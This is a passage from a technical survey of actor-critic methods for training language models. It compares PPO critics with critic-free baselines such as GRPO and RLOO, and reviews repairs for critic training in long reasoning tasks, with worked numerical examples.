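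Ziegler and colleagues (2019) brought this method to language models. They used PPO to train the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with a reward model trained on people's choices among four continuations. They also added a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, which Jaques and colleagues had already used for music and dialogue. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of the text. With 60,000 comparisons, the summarisation models mostly learned to copy sentences from the source.

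Stiennon and colleagues (2020) got much better summaries by collecting comparisons in large batches and checking the judges' work more closely. Judges preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. They also gave the critic its own network, which started as a copy of the reward model, so that training the critic couldn't damage the policy. InstructGPT also used a separate critic that started from the reward model.

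| Component | Source | Change for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Actor paired with a critic | Barto, Sutton and Anderson | Both are large networks that start from trained models |
| Policy gradient with a baseline | Williams | Each output is a token |
| Learned values in the gradient | Sutton and colleagues | The critic estimates one value per state, not one per action |
| Critic that learns faster than the actor | Konda and Tsitsiklis | The ratio of learning rates is fixed, and often 1 |
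| Parallel sampling | Mnih and colleagues (A3C), and A2C | Prompts replace copies of a game |
| GAE | Schulman and colleagues | The discount factor is 1 |
| Limit on each policy update | Schulman and colleagues (TRPO, PPO) | Little change |
| Critic for generated text | Bahdanau and colleagues | The critic usually sees no reference answer |
| Reward learned from comparisons | Christiano and colleagues | Judges compare whole answers, and the reward model is usually frozen |
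| KL penalty towards the starting model | Jaques and colleagues; Ziegler and colleagues | Part of the reward for each token |
| Separate critic copied from the reward model | Stiennon and colleagues | Kept in InstructGPT; later teams vary the starting point |

### How text differs from games and robots

The methods in the table were mostly designed for tasks with random outcomes, frequent rewards, an untrained policy and a reward the designers could specify. Language-model training has none of these features, and each difference affects how useful a critic is.

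Deterministic transitions make a critic simpler, since it only has to predict V(s), but also make it easier to do without. A program can return to any prompt or partial answer and sample as many continuations as compute allows, which is rarely possible with a physical robot. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), gives two reasons why methods without a critic have become the default, namely this ease of resampling and the memory that a full-sized critic takes up. Agents are a partial exception because, as *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out, users' replies and software tools' output are unpredictable. Returning to an earlier state may then require restoring a whole computer environment, or may be impossible.

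Giving a single reward at the end strengthens the case for a critic but also makes the critic harder to train. Delayed feedback was the original reason for having a critic, and a 10,000-token proof with one mark at the end is an extreme case of it. In a game with frequent points, an observed reward soon corrects a bad prediction, but here bootstrapped predictions are based only on later predictions until the text ends. The return from a pass-or-fail reward has a variance of at most 0.25 however long the answer is, though the noise in the gradient still grows with length because the same reward multiplies every token's term.

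The policy also starts from a trained language model, so it already produces fluent and often correct answers. In most positions, it gives nearly all the probability to a few tokens. Its samples therefore vary less than those of an untrained policy, and a rough baseline may be good enough.

The learned reward weakens the case for a critic a little further. A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so it adds no randomness of its own. It can score sixteen answers to one prompt as easily as one answer to each of sixteen prompts. Also, even a perfectly accurate critic cannot correct a faulty reward.

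### Is it really a one-step problem?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that language-model training has simplified reinforcement learning so much that little of it is left. They say the task has become a contextual bandit, the one-decision setup described earlier for InstructGPT, in which the prompt is the context and the whole answer is the action.

Samineni and colleagues focus mainly on GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method without a critic. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets the result as its advantage. For example, if 2 of 8 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each token of a correct answer then gets an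 advantage of 1.73, and each token of a wrong one gets −0.58. Without the KL penalty and clipping, this amounts to imitation training on the model's own correct answers, plus a weaker push away from its wrong ones. On GSM8K and the number puzzle Countdown, Samineni and colleagues found that filtered imitation of this kind performed about as well as GRPO.

The argument rests on the assumptions that the state is just the text so far and that every token gets equal credit. The first is true of all text generation, but the second is a choice by GRPO's designers and isn't used in PPO with a critic. Intermediate states can also differ greatly in value, as in the multiplication example. The argument is therefore a good description of GRPO, but it doesn't establish that the task itself has only one step.

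*Learning from Failures* (2026) defines a contextual bandit as a problem in which the expected reward of an option doesn't depend on the policy. A finished answer fits this definition, but a half-written one doesn't, because its value depends on the policy that will finish it. If whole answers are the only actions, a critic only has to predict the expected reward for each prompt, and the average of a few samples estimates that well. This prediction has uses besides computing advantages. *S3AC* (2026) describes an actor-critic system that also uses its value model to select training prompts.

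### What the KL penalty makes the policy aim for

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, with the prompt left out of the notation, the task is to choose the probabilities π(y) that maximise

J = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

R(y) is the same as β log exp(R(y)/β), so the two sums combine:

J = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) ] )

The expression in square brackets is positive but doesn't add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its total, Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β), gives a proper distribution:

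π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the objective gives

J = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore π\*, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives B a probability of about 0.45. With β = 0.1, it gives B more than 0.999. At InstructGPT's value of 0.02, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. A policy that reached this optimum would put almost all its probability on whatever the reward model scored highest, even if that score was a mistake. Training runs stop long before that,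 so the policy is limited by the length of training as well as by β.

A similar formula holds for partial answers when transitions are deterministic and the only reward comes at the end, as *Q♯* (2025) sets out:

V\*(s) = β log E[ exp(R/β) | s ]

The average here is over the ways the reference model might finish the answer. If half of them earn 1 and half earn 0, the ordinary value is 0.5, but with β = 0.5 this "soft" value is about 0.72. It is higher because the optimal policy would favour the better continuations. The best choice of token then follows the same pattern as the best choice of answer:

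π\*(a | s) = π₀(a | s) exp( [V\*(s′) − V\*(s)] / β )

where s′ is the state after token a. The method in *Q♯* uses this result directly. It trains a separate value network, leaves the language model's weights frozen, and uses the predicted values to adjust the probability of each token during generation.

### Soft actor-critic and DPO

Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a standard method for robot control. Like other maximum-entropy methods, it maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy H(π) = −Σ π log π. The penalised objective in RLHF has the same form. If the reference model gave all N possible answers equal probability, the KL divergence from it would be log N − H(π), and the penalised objective would be the expected reward plus βH(π), minus a constant. However, RLHF pulls the policy towards a language model, while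 SAC pulls it towards uniform randomness, which for text would be gibberish.

The algorithms differ more than the objectives do. SAC has two features that PPO lacks. It is off-policy, which means it can learn from data that earlier policies produced. It also keeps a slowly updated copy of its critic to provide stable targets, as *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

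Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, starts from the formula for π\* and solves it for the reward:

R(x, y) = β log( π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over all possible answers. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels in that difference. The usual reward-model loss therefore becomes a loss on the policy:

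L = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

Training on this loss is ordinary supervised learning from a fixed set of comparisons, with no reward model. The policy generates no answers during training, so it gets no feedback on new answers of its own, and there are no returns for a critic to predict. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in theory, but with limited data and imperfect training they can produce different policies.

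The optimal policy contains the information that a critic would provide. Taking logarithms in the formula for the best token gives β log(π\*/π₀) = V\*(s′) − V\*(s), which is an advantage of the same form as before, with soft values in place of ordinary ones. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* explores using such log-ratios to score agents' steps after training. The formula requires deterministic transitions, so it does not hold exactly when users or tools respond unpredictably.

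### Could the policy learn directly through the critic?

Actor-critic methods use the critic in two ways. In A2C, TRPO and PPO, it reduces the variance of updates that depend on sampled rewards. In the continuous-control methods SAC, DDPG and TD3, the actor learns to maximise the critic's output by using its gradient. Yang and colleagues found in June 2026 that work on large language models had used the critic only to reduce variance, and described learning through the critic as unexplored. The practical reasons they give are that calculating gradients through a very large critic takes a lot of compute, and that the versions of SAC for discrete actions assume a small set of actions, whereas a language model chooses among 32,000 to 150,000 tokens.

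Bahdanau's 2016 translation system came close to this, because it updated the actor using the critic's estimates for all the candidate tokens. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) also departs from PPO's pattern, with a critic that predicts what might follow from an action and writes an assessment in words instead of giving a number.

In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (October 2026), Han, Hu and Liu trained a policy through a learned critic. The policy was a continuous flow model, an unusual kind of language model that starts with random numbers, refines them over several steps into representations of all the tokens at once, and turns these into words only at the end. Everything before that last step is differentiable. The critic takes the partly refined representations as input and predicts whether a program will accept the finished answer. Training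 adjusts one refinement step in the direction that raises the prediction.

The method reliably improved the model on four kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku and Countdown. The critic's errors matter much more in this design than in PPO, because they directly change the direction of the update. Han and colleagues check how well the critic separates successes from failures in recent samples, and train it further if its accuracy is too low. Their result does not contradict the survey's finding for ordinary models that write one token at a time.

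### The value-gradient account

GRPO works well without a critic, although classical theory suggests that such methods should struggle to assign credit over long sequences. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) propose in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that the policy's gradient calculation does part of what a critic would do.

The derivation begins with an imaginary model in which every step, including the choice of each token, is differentiable. Backpropagating through this model gives the derivative of the final return with respect to each earlier state. On average, this derivative equals the gradient of the value function, so it provides information about value without a critic. In a real model, sampling tokens breaks the chain of derivatives. But a transformer's attention lets each position read the internal representations of earlier positions directly, so gradients can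 still flow backwards through attention.

According to their analysis, the part that sampling removes is at most C√(H / log |V|) per step, where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution, |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and C is a constant that depends on the model. With 100,000 tokens, the square root is about 0.09 when H is 0.1 nats and 0.42 when H is 2 nats. Trained language models have low entropy at most positions, which would explain why the missing part does little harm.

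The theory predicts that reinforcement learning helps most when this signal is strong and the model still has room to improve. Asadulaev and colleagues tested this prediction on 20 checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with 1 billion parameters. The model had to copy one of four labels from the prompt, and the reward was the probability it gave to the right label. The predicted gains had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the actual gains. Combining the prediction with each checkpoint's starting reward gave a correlation of about 0.73 with the final reward, partly because the final reward includes the starting reward.

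This is weak evidence about long answers because the test's answer is a single label, with no long sequence over which to assign credit. The researchers call the setup partly toy-like. Their theory also doesn't account for GRPO still rewarding a wrong step, such as the "48" in the multiplication example, when the final answer is right. Gradients that flow through attention don't change the sign of that advantage. The researchers also count PPO among the methods without a critic, though PPO is usually classified as having one. The survey's explanation, that repeated sampling takes little compute and replaces the critic, needs fewer assumptions.

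### Rewards trained against the policy

Learned rewards also appear in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A generator produces images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Ho and Ermon applied the idea to behaviour in 2016 with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Their discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the policy's, and TRPO trains the policy to produce actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. In the terms used here, GAIL's discriminator is a reward model, not a critic, because it defines the goal.

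The reward model in RLHF learns from comparisons instead of expert examples, so it can give higher scores to answers that are better than any people wrote. A discriminator isn't trained to score anything above a perfect imitation of the expert examples. However, it keeps training on the policy's latest output, so if the policy finds a flaw in it, the next update can correct that flaw. These constant updates make adversarial training notoriously unstable. A frozen reward model gives the policy a steadier target, but the policy can exploit any flaw it finds for the rest of the run.

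## Why is the critic hard to train, and which repairs work?

A critic has to learn average outcomes from a single observed outcome for each answer, and that average shifts as the policy changes. At λ = 1 the critic's errors only add noise, but at lower values they can push the policy in the wrong direction.

Training models for long reasoning exposed the difficulty of training a critic. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, a ByteDance team used PPO with its usual settings to train the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. The model's answers soon became much shorter, and its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics exam, reached only 5.6%. GRPO, which has no critic, reached 35.8%.

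### A biased start and a fading reward

The ByteDance team traced the shrinking answers to the critic having started as a copy of a reward model. The reward model had been trained to score only finished answers, and it gave lower scores to text that was further from completion. The critic's prediction therefore rose as an answer went on, regardless of the answer's quality, and GAE counted each rise as an advantage. If the prediction rises by a spurious 0.01 per token and λ = 0.95, these rises add about 0.20 to the advantage of a token far from the end, but only 0.08 to that of a token with ten such rises to come. The program that checked the answers did not favour any length, so the team concluded that the bias towards early tokens had made the answers shorter.

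Their repair is to pretrain the critic on the final rewards of answers sampled from a frozen policy. The critic's loss fell quickly at first, as its predictions moved into the right range, and then slowly, which the team interprets as the critic learning which tokens help. The slow stage mattered, since AIME accuracy after 100 steps of reinforcement learning was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining and 30.1% with 100. With 150 steps of pretraining it was 25.1%, possibly because the critic had begun to overfit.

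The other problem is that the final reward's weight shrinks with distance from the end of the answer. At λ = 0.95 this effect was already strong over a 53-token summary. Over 100 tokens the weight falls to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, and over 1,000 tokens to about 5 × 10⁻²³. The reward's weight in the critic's training targets shrinks in the same way, so when the critic misjudges the opening of a long answer, the observed reward does almost nothing to correct it.

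VC-PPO uses a different λ for each network. The critic trains with λ = 1, so its target at every position is the actual outcome, while the policy uses a λ below 1 to reduce noise. With the critic's λ fixed at 1, setting the policy's λ to 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1 gave AIME accuracies of 34.3%, 41.3%, 41.9% and 29.4%, respectively. The paper argues that the policy can use any critic without extra bias, but its derivation removes only the baseline V(sₜ). When λ is below 1, the critic's predictions for later positions remain in the estimate, and their errors still bias the update.

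VC-PPO's improvement over GRPO was mostly in mathematics, which made up most of the training data. With longer answers allowed, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME 2024 against GRPO's 38.9%, but GRPO was slightly ahead on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, at 49.4% to 48.8%.

In a follow-up, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, made the policy's λ depend on the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

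With α set to 0.05, λ is 0.95 for a 400-token answer and 0.998 for a 10,000-token answer. GAE's lookahead is roughly 1/(1 − λ) tokens, so this rule keeps it at about 5% of the answer's length.

VAPO made seven changes to PPO and raised the same model's AIME 2024 score from 5 to 60. Without critic pretraining the score was 11, without the separate λ it was 33, and without the length rule it was 45. Removing any one of the other four changes, which affect the policy update and answer sampling, lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. The seven losses add up to 123 points, more than twice the total gain of 55, so the repairs depend on one another and the losses don't measure separate contributions.

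The length rule doesn't by itself bring the reward back to the start of an answer. The final reward reaches the first token with a weight of about e^(−1/α) at any length, and for VAPO's α that is only 2 × 10⁻⁹. Later teams chose settings closer to 1. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, used an α of 0.4, and *S3AC* describes training with 1.5. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, tested a fixed λ of 0.999888, which they chose so that about 40% of the reward would reach the first of 8,192 tokens. For an answer of that length, the settings compare as follows:

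| Setting | λ | Weight of the final reward at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.95 | 0.95 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸³ |
| α = 0.05 | 0.9976 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| α = 0.4 | 0.9997 | 0.08 |
| Fixed at 0.999888 | 0.999888 | 0.40 |
| α = 1.5 | 0.99992 | 0.51 |

On a set of computer-generated puzzles, Venkatraman and colleagues got clearly higher rewards with λ = 0.999888 than with λ = 1. They point out that several earlier studies could have missed a useful range just below 1 because they compared λ = 1 only with much smaller values, which reduce the reward to almost nothing over a long answer.

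A critic that starts from an ordinary language model avoids the reward model's bias but has a new, untrained output layer. *S3AC* explains how this layer can slow learning in the rest of the network. The output layer's gradient is the prediction error times the network's internal activations, while the gradient passed back to the network is the same error times the layer's small weights. Training programs commonly scale down the whole gradient if its total size exceeds 1. If the output layer's gradient has a size of 20 and the network's has a size of 0.5 (invented figures), the network's gradient shrinks to 0.025 and the network learns very slowly. *S3AC* starts the output layer with very small weights to keep its first predictions from being too large, and raises the gradient limit from 1 to 10.

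They also pretrain the critic on answers from several policies of different strengths, because the initial policy rarely writes long, correct answers and a critic trained only on that policy's output would see few of them. In their comparison, the broader data improved the critic's early predictions and the policy's later progress.

The critic's learning rate can matter as much as its starting point. A common measure of a critic is its explained variance:

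EV = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

A critic's explained variance is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if it always predicts the same value. *T1* (2026), a paper on agents that work in a computer terminal, reports an explained variance of −39 for a 27-billion-parameter model when the critic's learning rate was 10 times the policy's. This means the variance of the critic's errors was 40 times the variance of the rewards. Doubling the critic's learning rate raised explained variance to 0.11, which is still low.

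### Impossible values and circular targets

Qi and colleagues looked for faults by changing a standard PPO program one part at a time. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly full reward on such a set, so falling short suggests a fault in the method. They used AIME 2025 as a separate test.

| Change, added to those above it | What happened |
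|---|---|
| None (PPO with λ = 1) | The reward rose and then collapsed |
| Limit each token's change in probability, not its ratio | Stable at λ = 1, unstable at λ = 0.99 |
| Keep predictions within the reward range | Stable at λ = 0.99, with the reward approaching 1 |
| Train the critic on the final reward | Faster and steadier learning |
| Stop normalising advantages | Similar training reward, better AIME 2025 score |
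| Length-adaptive λ for the policy | Faster than λ = 1, with less overfitting than λ = 0.99 |

The first repair, DPPO, changes the policy update rather than the critic. PPO's clipping limits the ratio between new and old probabilities, so under the usual limit a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a rare token with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. DPPO instead sets the same limit on the absolute change in probability for every token. Qi and colleagues then lowered λ to 0.99 so that the critic's errors would affect the update, which let them test the remaining repairs.

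A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, so no true value can lie outside that range. The usual output layer can produce any number, and in the unstable run its predictions did leave the range. Qi and colleagues passed the output z through a function that keeps it inside:

V = R_min + (R_max − R_min) × (½ + arctan(z)/π)

With rewards of 0 and 1, an output of 0 becomes 0.5 and an output of 10 becomes about 0.97. The method requires a known reward range. Scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model have no natural limits, so a developer would have to impose limits before using the method with those scores.

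VC-PPO uses a separate λ for the critic so that the critic trains on the final reward. With λ = 0.99, the target for a position 1,000 tokens from the end includes only 0.004% of the final reward, and the rest of the target comes from the critic's own earlier predictions. A critic can match such a target almost perfectly while being wrong about the outcome, so the problem is easy to overlook. In the run with these targets, explained variance rose quickly to nearly 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. Developers who monitor explained variance therefore need to measure it against the actual rewards.

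Normalising the advantages does harm late in training. As the policy approaches full reward, its advantages and updates should shrink towards zero. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation scales them up again, so leftover errors of about 0.01 become a training signal of about 1.

The larger tests compared the full recipe with two alternatives, all using DPPO. One was an older critic method that already had the separate λ and the length rule but kept the unbounded output and the normalisation. The other used no critic and sampled 16 answers per prompt. The recipe beat both on about 40,300 mathematics problems, again with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In this setting, removing the bound on predictions clearly hurt, while restoring normalisation made only a modest difference, perhaps because the policy was still far from full reward. The recipe also beat the older critic method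 on two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion for each token. On one of these versions, the older method's AIME 2025 accuracy stopped improving after 100 steps.

In the only test outside mathematics, a language model graded answers to open-ended prompts against written criteria. This test is the closest of the experiments to RLHF, since the others used a program to check answers. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the new recipe learned fastest, but the method without a critic eventually caught up.

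### Unfinished answers and noisy prompts

Some answers hit the length limit before they are complete. Many teams leave these out of the policy's update because their rewards give little information about the reasoning. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) found that also leaving them out of the critic's training changes the policy's goal.

Suppose the policy finishes half its answers to a prompt, and finished answers receive an average reward of 0.8 while unfinished ones receive 0. The true value of the prompt is 0.4, but a critic trained only on finished answers predicts 0.8. A typical finished answer then gets an advantage of zero instead of +0.4, so the policy gets no credit for finishing. Zhou and colleagues prove that if such a critic accurately predicts the average reward of finished answers, and the whole answer is treated as one action, the policy maximises that average regardless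 of how many answers it finishes.

The same thing happened when Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, was trained on programming problems. The average reward of finished answers rose, but eventually almost every answer ran past the length limit and the overall reward stayed low. The most stable of three options was to use the unfinished answers to train the critic but not the actor, although the reward still dropped sharply once.

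They attribute much of the remaining trouble to differences between prompts. For the critic's output layer, the expected squared size of the gradient is proportional to

(V − E[R])² + Var(R)

The first term shrinks as the critic improves, but the second doesn't. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, a well-trained critic's squared gradient is about 100 times larger on the second. A few prompts with widely varying rewards can then dominate each update. Zhou and colleagues divide each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, which they estimate from 16 or 32 answers. They also split each batch into four parts, so an extreme gradient affects only its own part.

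With all these repairs, the best validation scores beat plain PPO's by 14.9% on programming, 2.3% on AIME 2024 and 9.5% on questions that require web-style search. These are relative gains from one run per method and task, so the small AIME gain could be chance. VAPO, run without one of its seven changes, was not stable on all three tasks, although the VAPO paper reported no crashes in its own mathematics runs.

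### Is one forward pass enough?

A standard critic makes its prediction from a partial answer in a single pass through the network. *Bringing Value Models Back* presents evidence that a single pass is too little computation, however well the critic is trained.

One experiment froze an 8-billion-parameter policy so that the correct predictions would not change, then trained critics of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. It measured the critics' error on 14,190 partial answers to mathematics problems, using 16 continuations to estimate the true value of each partial answer. The average error was about the same at every size but varied sharply between seeds.

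Their explanation comes from complexity theory. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the length of the input. The class TC⁰ contains those that certain circuits of fixed depth can solve, however long the input. In one pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in TC⁰. Earlier theoretical work constructed decision tasks whose optimal values are as hard to compute as anything in P. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, as most theorists believe, no such transformer can compute these values in one pass. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can, because each new token allows another pass.

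This argument is weaker for real critics than it may seem. It concerns exact values on specially constructed tasks with inputs of any length, so it doesn't rule out a good estimate for a half-finished exam problem. It also assumes that the length of the reasoning can grow polynomially with the length of the input, while the critic in these experiments could write at most 1,024 tokens, a gap the researchers acknowledge.

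Other evidence suggests that critic size does help. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that larger critics steadily raised the policy's best score. That study measured the policy's results during training, not the critic's error on a frozen policy, so both findings can be true. *S3AC* also reports gains from single-pass critics when training models of up to 397 billion parameters, so such critics can evidently be good enough to be useful.

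The alternative in *Bringing Value Models Back* is Generative Actor-Critic, or GenAC, in which the critic is a language model that reasons in text and then gives a whole number from 0 to 10. The program divides the number by 10 to get a value. The critic scores the answer in segments of about 120 tokens, and its prompt includes the policy's size and its recent average reward. It first imitates reasoning written by GPT-5 and then trains by reinforcement learning with the reward

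1 − (R − v)²

where v is its prediction and R is the policy's actual reward. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − v)², which is highest when v = p.

GPT-5 was a poor critic. Given the same prompt, it had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. GPT-5 can evaluate the mathematics, but it has not been trained on how this policy tends to continue.

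The reasoning critic's error was 20% lower than a standard critic's on new problems of the kind used in training, and 52% lower on AIME 2024. When the critics had to pick the best of eight possible next segments, the reasoning critic was right 33% of the time and the standard critic 20%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The policy improved much less. GenAC averaged 51.9% over six mathematics tests, compared with 50.9% for VC-PPO and 50.0% for GRPO. GenAC's figure comes from one run, while the other two are each averages of three. GenAC beat VC-PPO's average on only three of the six tests.

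Each GenAC training step took about 2.1 times as much computation as a PPO step. The full run, including pretraining, took about 4.5 times as much as GRPO. The researchers calculate that scoring longer segments, or training the critic on only some of its own outputs, would reduce the computation considerably.

*Trust the Critic More* (2026) uses the same kind of critic with λ = 0, so the policy's update doesn't need the answer's final reward. The critic's errors then enter the update in full, so the critic must be very accurate.

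### Giving the critic more information

A critic judging a half-filled Sudoku grid has to work out whether the entries fit the solution, which means solving much of the puzzle. Seeing the solution makes this far easier. Developers can show the critic the solution because they discard the critic after training, and only the policy has to work without it. Researchers call such a critic privileged, and used the idea in simulated robotics before applying it to language models.

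As with any baseline, the average update stays unbiased if λ = 1 and the extra information is independent of the token being evaluated. Other answers to the same prompt meet this independence condition, and so does a reference answer, because it was fixed before the policy wrote anything. Feedback on the answer being evaluated does not meet the condition. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) warns that violating it can make the policy converge to a worse solution.

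The reference answer and other sampled answers help the critic because they make the value easier for a real network to compute. The other answers are also recent evidence of what the changing policy can do. For a fixed policy, neither input changes the value that the critic should predict, because the prompt already determines the reference answer and separately sampled answers don't affect how the current answer will end.

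Venkatraman and colleagues compared a privileged critic, an ordinary critic and the group's average reward, using a 4-billion-parameter model and λ = 1. The tasks were computer-generated reasoning puzzles, predicting the inputs or outputs of programs, and Sudoku played one cell at a time. Training with the privileged critic ended with the highest reward in every setting. Its lead over the ordinary critic was largest on Sudoku, where it was given the completed grid. On the program task, it was given the three other answers in the group and their rewards, but no reference answer. It still beat the group average there, while the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the average.

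These results cover tasks beyond mathematics and use two or three runs per method, more than most of the studies above report. However, the curves show reward during training, not accuracy on a separate test. The critics also needed extra hardware. On the reasoning puzzles, runs with a critic used four eight-GPU machines, while runs with the group average used two.

Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, gave the critic one correct and one incorrect answer from the same group, labelled as such, whenever the group contained both. On five mathematics competitions, a 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.3% with this critic and 43.5% with ordinary PPO, while an 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 51.6% and 47.9%. Showing the critic only the correct final answer gave 45.6% and 48.5% for the two policies, respectively, so most of the benefit came from seeing worked attempts.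 Removing the labels also erased most of the gain. With the labelled attempts, a critic of 0.6 billion parameters brought the smaller policy to 47.8%, and using a critic of that size would reduce memory requirements.

Giving the critic more information doesn't always produce a better policy. On their 1,460 problems, Qi and colleagues found that showing the critic the reference answers made the policy learn faster, but the policy's AIME 2025 score began to fall sooner, a sign of overfitting. On the 40,300 problems, the same information improved both training and the AIME score. In the test with written grading criteria, showing them to the critic raised its explained variance but did not improve the policy.

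### Blending the critic with the group average

Venkatraman and colleagues also propose a way to limit the damage from a critic that isn't ready. Their method, TETHER, mixes two baselines:

b = (1 − ρ)B + ρV

B is the average reward of the other answers in the group, V is the critic's prediction for the current position, and ρ is a weight between 0 and 1. If the other answers average 0.5, the critic predicts 0.9 and ρ is 0.25, the baseline is 0.6. A token at that position in a correct answer then gets an advantage of 0.4.

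Training starts with ρ = 0, so the critic has no influence at first. After each batch, the program finds the weight that would have predicted the rewards best:

ρ\* = E[ (R − B)(V − B) ] / E[ (V − B)² ]

The program limits the new weight to between 0 and 1 and averages it with earlier estimates. The weight rises if moving from the group average towards the critic's prediction would have reduced the error. The program uses the new weight only for the next batch, because a weight fitted to an answer's own reward would break the independence condition.

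TETHER earned more reward than the ordinary critic on all four tasks compared, the three above plus formal mathematical proofs. Compared with using the group average alone, it did better on the reasoning puzzles and the proofs, about as well on the program task, and worse on Sudoku. All these runs again used 4-billion-parameter models.

On Sudoku, ρ rose higher than on any other task, even though the ordinary critic performed worst there. By the end of training, the critic was predicting rewards well. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that a poor critic slowed the policy's early learning and that the policy never caught up. They pretrained their critics for only 20 updates, and expect that much longer pretraining, on answers from a variety of policies, would help.

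## When is a critic better than comparing several answers?

TETHER blends a group average with a critic's prediction, but the group average can also serve as the whole baseline, so that no critic has to be trained. Most open-source projects moved to this approach after 2024. Recent experiments suggest that a critic is still worth training when rollouts are scarce or long, and that its advantage shrinks as the number of rollouts per update grows.

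### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a mathematics problem, and a program gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1.

Leave-one-out REINFORCE, or RLOO, compares each answer with the average of the others. For k answers, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1)

The first answer's baseline is (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or 1/3, so its advantage is 2/3. The second answer's baseline is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 2/3, so its advantage is −2/3. Kool and colleagues proposed this estimator in 2019, and *Back to Basics* (2024) applied it to RLHF. Lambert explains that leaving out an answer's own reward makes the baseline independent of that answer, which keeps the update unbiased.

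GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the average of all four rewards, 0.5, from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation, also 0.5 here. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") as a correction that leaves out the division.

| | Baseline, correct answer | Baseline, wrong answer | Advantage, correct answer | Advantage, wrong answer |
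|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 0.33 | 0.67 | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| GRPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |

An average that includes the answer's own reward breaks the independence condition, but the harm is slight. If R̄ is the average of all k rewards, a little algebra turns the RLOO advantage into

Aᵢ = k/(k − 1) × (Rᵢ − R̄)

Dr. GRPO's advantage is therefore always (k − 1)/k times RLOO's, or three quarters of it with four answers. This makes the average update smaller but doesn't change its direction. According to Lambert, the remaining differences between GRPO and RLOO are mostly practical. GRPO usually adds the KL penalty as a separate loss term, while RLOO subtracts it from the reward. GRPO also uses PPO's clipping.

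All three methods give every token in an answer the same advantage, even when some steps are right and others are wrong. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If a policy solves a problem 90% of the time, all the answers in a group of four will be correct about 66% of the time. With a critic, a developer could use those four rollouts on four different prompts.

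### GRPO's two divisions

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. The division triples the advantages when one answer in eight is correct (a standard deviation of about 0.33), but only doubles them when four in eight are correct (0.5). Very hard and very easy prompts therefore gain influence, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias.

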